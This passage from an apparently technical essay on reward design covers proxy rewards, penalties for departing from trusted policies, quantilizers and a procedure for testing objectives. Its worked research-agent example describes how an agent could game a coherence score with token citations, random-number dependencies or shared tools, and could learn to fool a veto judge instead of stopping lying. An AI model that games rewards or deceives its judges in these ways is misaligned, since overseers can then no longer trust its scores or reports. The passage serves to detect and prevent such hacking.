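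This gives a stopping rule for a designer who knows that the angle is at most $\theta$. She should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of change in visit counts falls below $\sin\theta$ times its greatest possible rate. For 30 degrees, that is half the greatest rate. The agent is then moving at 60 degrees to the proxy, so a true reward another 30 degrees away has stopped rising. The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the designer underestimates the angle, the rule may not prevent a fall.

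With language models, a simple way to apply pressure is to generate $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that the chosen answer beats a random one on the proxy with probability $n/(n+1)$, or 99 per cent for $n = 99$, while the loss in true reward can grow roughly with the square root of $n$. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), under fairly general conditions the true reward has at most one turning point as this kind of pressure increases, so if it rises and then starts to fall, more pressure won't raise it again.

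### Staying close to a trusted policy

The designer can also penalise the agent for departing from a policy she trusts. *Correlated Proxies* proves a lower bound on how much the true reward $R$ improves over a trusted policy $\pi_0$ when the agent optimises a proxy $\tilde{R}$:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

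Here $r$ is the correlation between the two rewards under the trusted policy, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under that policy. The last term, $\chi^2$, measures how much the agent's visits differ from the trusted policy's. A value of 1 means the steps the agent takes are on average twice as common in its runs as in the trusted runs. With $r = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, a proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. With $\chi^2 = 4$, even a proxy gain of 1.1 standard deviations does not guarantee any improvement.

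In a traffic simulator, the trusted policy had a true reward of −2,280. Training on the proxy alone gave −57,380, and adding the penalty gave −1,150, close to the −930 from training on the true reward. In a pandemic simulator, the best penalty recovered only about a fifth of the possible improvement. These results use the best penalty strength for each environment, which a designer who can't measure the true reward would have to guess. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains against the worst true reward that the correlation allows, and reports better worst-case results in five environments.

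The guarantee is much weaker for holistic scores. We can apply the bound to them by treating a whole run as one step, but small departures at each step then compound. If each of 200 steps on its own has a $\chi^2$ of 0.05, the $\chi^2$ for the whole run is $1.05^{200} - 1$, or about 17,000. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy would have to improve by 79 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed anything.

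Developers of language models usually measure departure from the trusted policy by *KL divergence*, which penalises rare outputs less severely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how this can fail when the score depends on the complete text. Suppose a flawed scorer gives a bonus of 1,000 to an output that the trusted policy writes once in a million runs. A policy that writes it once in a thousand runs gains 1 point on average, and its KL divergence is only about 0.006. If the scorer also makes errors a thousand times larger, and these are not too rare, the agent can get the same gain with even less divergence. The proxy score can then rise without limit while the work gets no better. The two reward models the paper examined didn't seem to make such extreme errors, and capping the score prevents the problem. Six hourly marks can't total more than 60, but a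 sum over a solution of any length has no cap, which is how Gao and colleagues' model scored 146 for a page of filler.

### The test procedure

The designer can start testing before she trains anything.

The designer should write several bad runs by hand, including one that does nothing, one that is mostly filler, one that does a trivial task well, one that saves its effort for the end and one that lies about its results. She should then score these and several good runs with the exact program she will use in training. Ten bad runs and ten good ones give 100 comparisons, and every bad run that beats a good one is a shortcut she would be training the agent to take.

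**Change good runs and see how the score moves.** The right movement depends on the goal:

- *Reorder the steps.* The score for sorting parcels should stay the same, while the score for a proof should collapse. If it doesn't, the objective ignores order.
- *Pad the run with empty steps.* If the score rises, the agent will learn to write filler. If it falls steeply, the agent may skip useful checks.
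- *Split each step into two without changing the work.* A higher score means that the agent can earn more by working in smaller steps.
- *Duplicate a good step.* A higher score means that the agent can collect the same reward again.

She can **raise the optimization pressure in stages**, either by keeping the best of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 runs according to the proxy or by saving the agent at regular points in training. At each stage, someone assesses the selected runs with a different, more careful method. If the proxy score and this held-out assessment rise together, she can continue. If the proxy score rises while the assessment stays flat, the agent is probably gaining from padding or from errors in the scorer. If the assessment falls, she should stop and read the runs. She should test often, because Skalse and colleagues describe cases where the true reward collapsed suddenly during training.

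Staged pressure can miss rare exploits. If one run in a thousand contains an exploit with a very high score, the best of 16 runs will contain it 1.6 per cent of the time, and the best of 256 will contain it 23 per cent. An agent may still learn the exploit under heavy training, so the handwritten runs remain necessary.

The held-out assessment has to be kept out of training. *Correlated Proxies* used a large reward model to check agents trained against a smaller one, but found that agents could hack the large model too if they trained on it. Human assessors are slower and harder to replace. Van Roy suggests having an AI compare two trajectories and give a short reason, so that a person only needs to agree or disagree. This saves time, but the check then depends on the AI's reason, which might be misleading.

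When a test fails, the designer has to find out what to repair. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes a flawed reward, which needs replacing, from an environment with bugs or missing limits, which needs changing. For example, the fault is in the reward if an agent is rewarded each time it places a parcel, and in the environment if the agent can read the answer file. The distinction is fuzzy because the reward and the environment define the task together.

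Simulated environments add errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates how badly a simulator can misrank policies. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator's probabilities are off by at most 1 per cent at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the simulator can reverse the order of two policies that differ by up to about 0.8 points out of a possible 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, that gap rises to about 50 out of 100. A simulator that is accurate enough for testing short tasks may therefore be too inaccurate for long ones.

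### The six-hour research agent

To test objectives for the research agent, the designer adds two bad runs to the scattered run (six marks of 7) and the sustained run (marks from 4 to 9). The *staged* run, from the earlier comparison of formulas, has marks of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 10. In the *trivial* run, the agent spends all day building a numbered index of the terms in one textbook, and does it so neatly that the reviewer gives every hour a 7.

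| Objective | Scattered | Sustained | Staged | Trivial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 42 | 39 | 15 | 42 |
| Discounted sum, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 32.8 | 29.0 | 10.0 | 32.8 |
| Minimum | 7 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Maximum | 7 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Final hour | 7 | 9 | 10 | 7 |

The sustained run does not rank first in any row. It ranks above the scattered run on the maximum and the final hour, but below the staged run on both.

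The designer therefore tries to reward coherence directly. She multiplies the sum by the share of hours, from the second onwards, that build on the hour before:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{hours that build on the hour before}}{\text{hours} - 1} \times \text{sum of marks}$$

A program measures the share by checking whether each hour's notes cite the previous hour's. The scattered run scores 0 × 42 = 0 and the sustained run scores 1 × 39 = 39. Before trusting this result, she changes the sustained run and scores it again.

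| Change to the sustained run | What the score should do | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the hours | Fall sharply | 0 |
| Add an hour that repeats earlier findings, marked 5 | Stay at 39 | 44 |
| Do hour 6 twice | Stay at 39 | 48 |
| Mark every half-hour instead of every hour | Stay at 39 | 78 |
| Alternate its hours with those of an equally good project | Double | 0 |

The formula passes only the first test. She can fix most of the failures by setting the run at six hours with one mark per hour, giving no marks for repeated work, and counting an hour if it builds on *any* earlier hour.

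The handwritten runs show a worse problem. Suppose the scattered agent opens each hour's notes with "following on from the previous hour" and a citation, then starts an unrelated question. The citations take seconds to write and don't change the research, but they raise the agent's share from 0 to 1, and it wins 42 to 39.

She replaces the citation count with a removal check. A program deletes the earlier work from the record and has a copy of the agent redo the later hour. If the later work stays the same apart from its citations, it didn't build on the earlier work. Since the agent makes some choices at random, two attempts will differ anyway, so she has to compare several attempts with the earlier work and several without it. Running ten of each for every hour from the second to the sixth would take 100 extra hours of agent time per six-hour run, which is practical for testing but probably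 not for every run in training.

The check also handles changes of direction well. If the agent discovers in hour three that its method fails and switches to another, hour four counts as building on hour three, because without hour three the agent might repeat the mistake. But an hour spent independently confirming an earlier result may not count, because good confirmation doesn't depend on the result it is checking.

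The token citations no longer help, so the scattered run falls back to 0. But the agent can create a dependence that has nothing to do with research. For example, it can end each hour by writing down a random number, then use it to pick the next question from a list. If the program removes the number, the agent picks a different question and the later work changes completely, so the scattered run gets 42 again.

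The designer could require the later work to get worse without the earlier work. The agent could then write a program in hour one that loads its data, and use it in every later hour. Those hours would go badly without the program, but the six questions would still be unrelated. To rule this out, a judge who understands the research has to decide whether the later hours depend on earlier findings or only on a shared tool, and agents can mislead judges.

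The trivial run legitimately passes every version of the check, because each hour's entries continue the numbering and refer to earlier ones. It scores 42, more than the sustained run. The agent's aims in the trivial run are perfectly coherent, so a better measure of coherence won't fix this. The designer has to choose the question herself or have someone assess whether the result was worth having.

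### Mixed designs

Since a sum and a whole-run judgement have different weaknesses, she might combine them.

| Design | What it buys | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of marks, with a judge who can veto the whole run | High marks can't make up for a rejected run | Fooling the judge |
| Sum of marks plus a weighted rating of the whole run | Every run gets some feedback | Trading coherence for marks |
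| Whole-run score plus potential-based step rewards | Possibly faster learning, with the same ranking of policies | Every fault in the whole-run score |
| Any of these, with a penalty for departing from trusted runs | Some protection from shortcuts nobody foresaw | Missing better ways to work |

With a veto, a rejected run scores 0. If the judge accepts only the sustained run, that run wins by 39 to 0, and the marks still help rank the accepted runs. A rating that is added to the sum is easier to outweigh. Suppose the judge rates the sustained run 8 and the scattered run 2. The sustained run then wins by 47 to 44, but an agent that raises its scattered marks from 7 to 8 gets 50 and wins. *Reward Function Design* repeats Byrnes's proposal to rate plans on both their outcome and whether humans remain in control. The essay leaves open whether to combine the two ratings by a weighted average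 or something more complicated. Under an average, a good enough outcome can make up for lost control.

A veto protects best when honest work usually succeeds. Suppose 90 per cent of honest attempts lead to an accepted run worth 39, for an average of 35.1. Scattered runs worth 42 would have to fool the judge 84 per cent of the time to do better. If the question is hard and only 30 per cent of honest attempts succeed, the average falls to 11.7, and fooling the judge 28 per cent of the time is enough. On hard questions, the judge may also reject every run early in training, in which case the agent learns nothing. *Correlated Proxies* criticises constraints more generally for moving the difficulty from writing the reward to writing the constraints.

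For whole-run scores, a *quantilizer* may offer a better guarantee than the $\chi^2$ bound. Taylor proposed the idea in 2016, and Skalse and colleagues mention it as an alternative to ordinary optimisation. A quantilizer generates runs from a trusted policy and picks one at random from the best-scoring fraction. If it picks from the top tenth, no kind of run can become more than ten times as common as under the trusted policy. An exploit that appears in one trusted run in a thousand would then appear in at most one selected run in a hundred. If that exploit has the highest score, always choosing the best of a thousand runs would select it 63 per cent of the time. But a quantilizer can't do anything the trusted policy never does.

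Training against a veto also changes what the veto measures. *Reward Function Design* argues that an agent can't tell a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught, so it will probably learn to avoid getting caught. The designer can check whether this has happened by giving a sample of accepted runs to a reviewer whose verdicts never enter training. If the training judge rejects fewer and fewer runs while this reviewer finds as many bad ones as before, the agent has learned to get past the judge.
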